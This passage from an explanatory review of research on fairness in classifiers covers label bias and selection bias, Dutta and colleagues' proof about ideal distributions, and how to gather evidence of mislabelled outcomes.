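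The study compared an untreated classifier, reweighing, a classifier with a penalty on its parity gap, and a version that calculated this penalty on separate, unbiased records without labels. On fair data, fairness and performance rose together. With selection bias, the ordinary penalty overcorrected, as the theory predicts, while the version that used unbiased records stayed accurate. Reweighing corrected selection bias but not label bias.

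As label bias grew, the untreated classifier's score on biased data first fell and then rose again. Favier and colleagues explain that when label bias is extreme, the label depends almost entirely on the group, so it is easy to predict. A high score on the recorded labels can therefore be a sign of severe bias.

A reviewer for NeurIPS, which published the paper in 2019, objected that all the data were synthetic and that the unbiased records the best method needs may be impossible to find. The second objection is serious because an organisation with a representative sample could use it to correct the weights directly.

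Favier and colleagues ran their own simulation ten times with equal base rates. A method that trains the classifier against an opponent trying to guess each person's group performed best under label bias and poorly under selection bias, as the theory predicts. Reweighing performed worse under selection bias than expected. They suspect this is because they trained a random forest, which may respond weakly to weights. Elkan's observation that decision trees choose similar splits whatever the class proportions supports that explanation. Legast, Fouss and Calders later injected both biases into real data sets with little discrimination and found that other characteristics of the data also affected how well the methods worked.

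### Do ideal data always exist?

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the recorded labels are right but that the features describe one group less clearly than the other. They prove that "ideal" distributions of the features always exist for which a classifier with equal recall for both groups is also the most accurate.

In one example, the only feature is an exam score with a standard deviation of 1. In group A, unsuitable people score 0 on average and suitable people score 4. In group B the averages are 1 and 4, so suitable and unsuitable people are harder to tell apart. Half of each group is suitable, so the most accurate cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 2 for group A and 2.5 for group B. Lowering group B's cut-off to 2 gives both groups the same recall.

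| | Cut-off | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Group B, most accurate | 2.5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Group B, equal recall | 2 | 90.9% | 86.0% | 97.7% |
| Group B in the ideal data | 2 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Equalizing recall lowers group B's accuracy by 2.4 points and its precision by about seven points. In the ideal data, where unsuitable people in both groups score 0 on average, equalizing recall doesn't reduce group B's accuracy or precision.

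The general proof measures how well a group's positives and negatives can be told apart by their Chernoff information, which describes how small the best classifier's error can be:

$$C(P_0,P_1)=-\min_{0<u<1}\log\sum_x P_0(x)^{1-u}P_1(x)^{u}$$

Here *P*₀ and *P*₁ are the distributions of the features among negatives and positives. The value is 2 for group A and 1.125 for group B. Dutta and colleagues construct new distributions for group B by multiplying powers of *P*₀ and *P*₁. They show that some choice of powers raises group B's value to 2 and also makes the equal-recall cut-off the best one.

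This proves that such distributions exist, but not that they describe any real population. Many cut-offs would be the most accurate for some distribution of scores. A cut-off of 3 for group B would be the most accurate if its unsuitable people scored 2 on average, but that is not a reason to use it. The further requirement that both groups be equally easy to classify singles out the cut-off of 2, and Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is an assumption. They also note that the ideal distributions are not unique. For an employer testing today's applicants, the lower cut-off admits more unsuitable people.

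The paper's most practical result is that an additional feature makes a group easier to classify if and only if it carries information about the label that the existing features do not. Suppose group B also takes a second test, on which unsuitable people score 1 on average and suitable people score 2. With equal recall, group B's accuracy rises from 90.9% to 92.7% and its precision from 86.0% to 88.9%. These gains apply to real applicants and do not depend on any assumption about an ideal world.

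### The case for testing on the recorded labels

Kamiran and Calders conceded that insisting on high accuracy is debatable if a biased process produced the labels. They still tested on the recorded labels, arguing that any guess about which were wrong would favour the methods that share its assumptions. Lenders makes a similar complaint about simulated data, where developers can build in exactly the bias that their method removes. Calders also worked on the two-label data set, which answers the objection to guessing by using exam results to determine which labels are wrong.

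The recorded labels may also be right. Kamiran and Calders describe a bank whose customers can repay a mortgage after losing a job if their families help them. The bank cannot observe family support, but it may correlate with ethnicity. The repayment records would then be accurate, ethnic groups would differ in how often they repay, and a classifier that approved each group at the same rate would approve more loans that fail. This loss of accuracy is real, but society may still accept it. In 2011, for example, the European Court of Justice ruled that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, even though men had historically had more accidents.

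The two sides therefore disagree mainly about facts that vary from one data set to another. Some evidence can help to settle them.

The most direct evidence of label bias is an independent measure of the outcome. Favier and colleagues cite an algorithm in American health care that used the cost of treatment as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score, which researchers could establish only because they had a measure of illness besides cost. Lenders points out that a bank has partial evidence of this kind, since it knows which of its borrowers repaid. It does not know whether the people it rejected would have repaid, but it could find out by lending to a small random sample of them.

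If people assigned the labels, an experiment like Lenders's pilot can test them for bias by giving them files that differ only in sex. A difference in their decisions proves bias, but it doesn't identify which past decisions were wrong. The conditions of Favier and colleagues can rule out some explanations without new data, but they require accurate probabilities for every group and set of features. They can never rule out that people are missing from the data if the true base rates might be equal.

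Even an independent outcome shows only what it measures. The exam results show who passed, and Lenders warns against using the data to infer who would have passed if everyone had had the same tutoring and support at home.

Collecting a second label for part of a data set need not be expensive. In SchoolPerformance, the biased labels are wrong for 15% of the girls and 30% of the boys who passed the exam, marking them as having failed. A random sample that included about 115 girls and 115 boys who passed would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.
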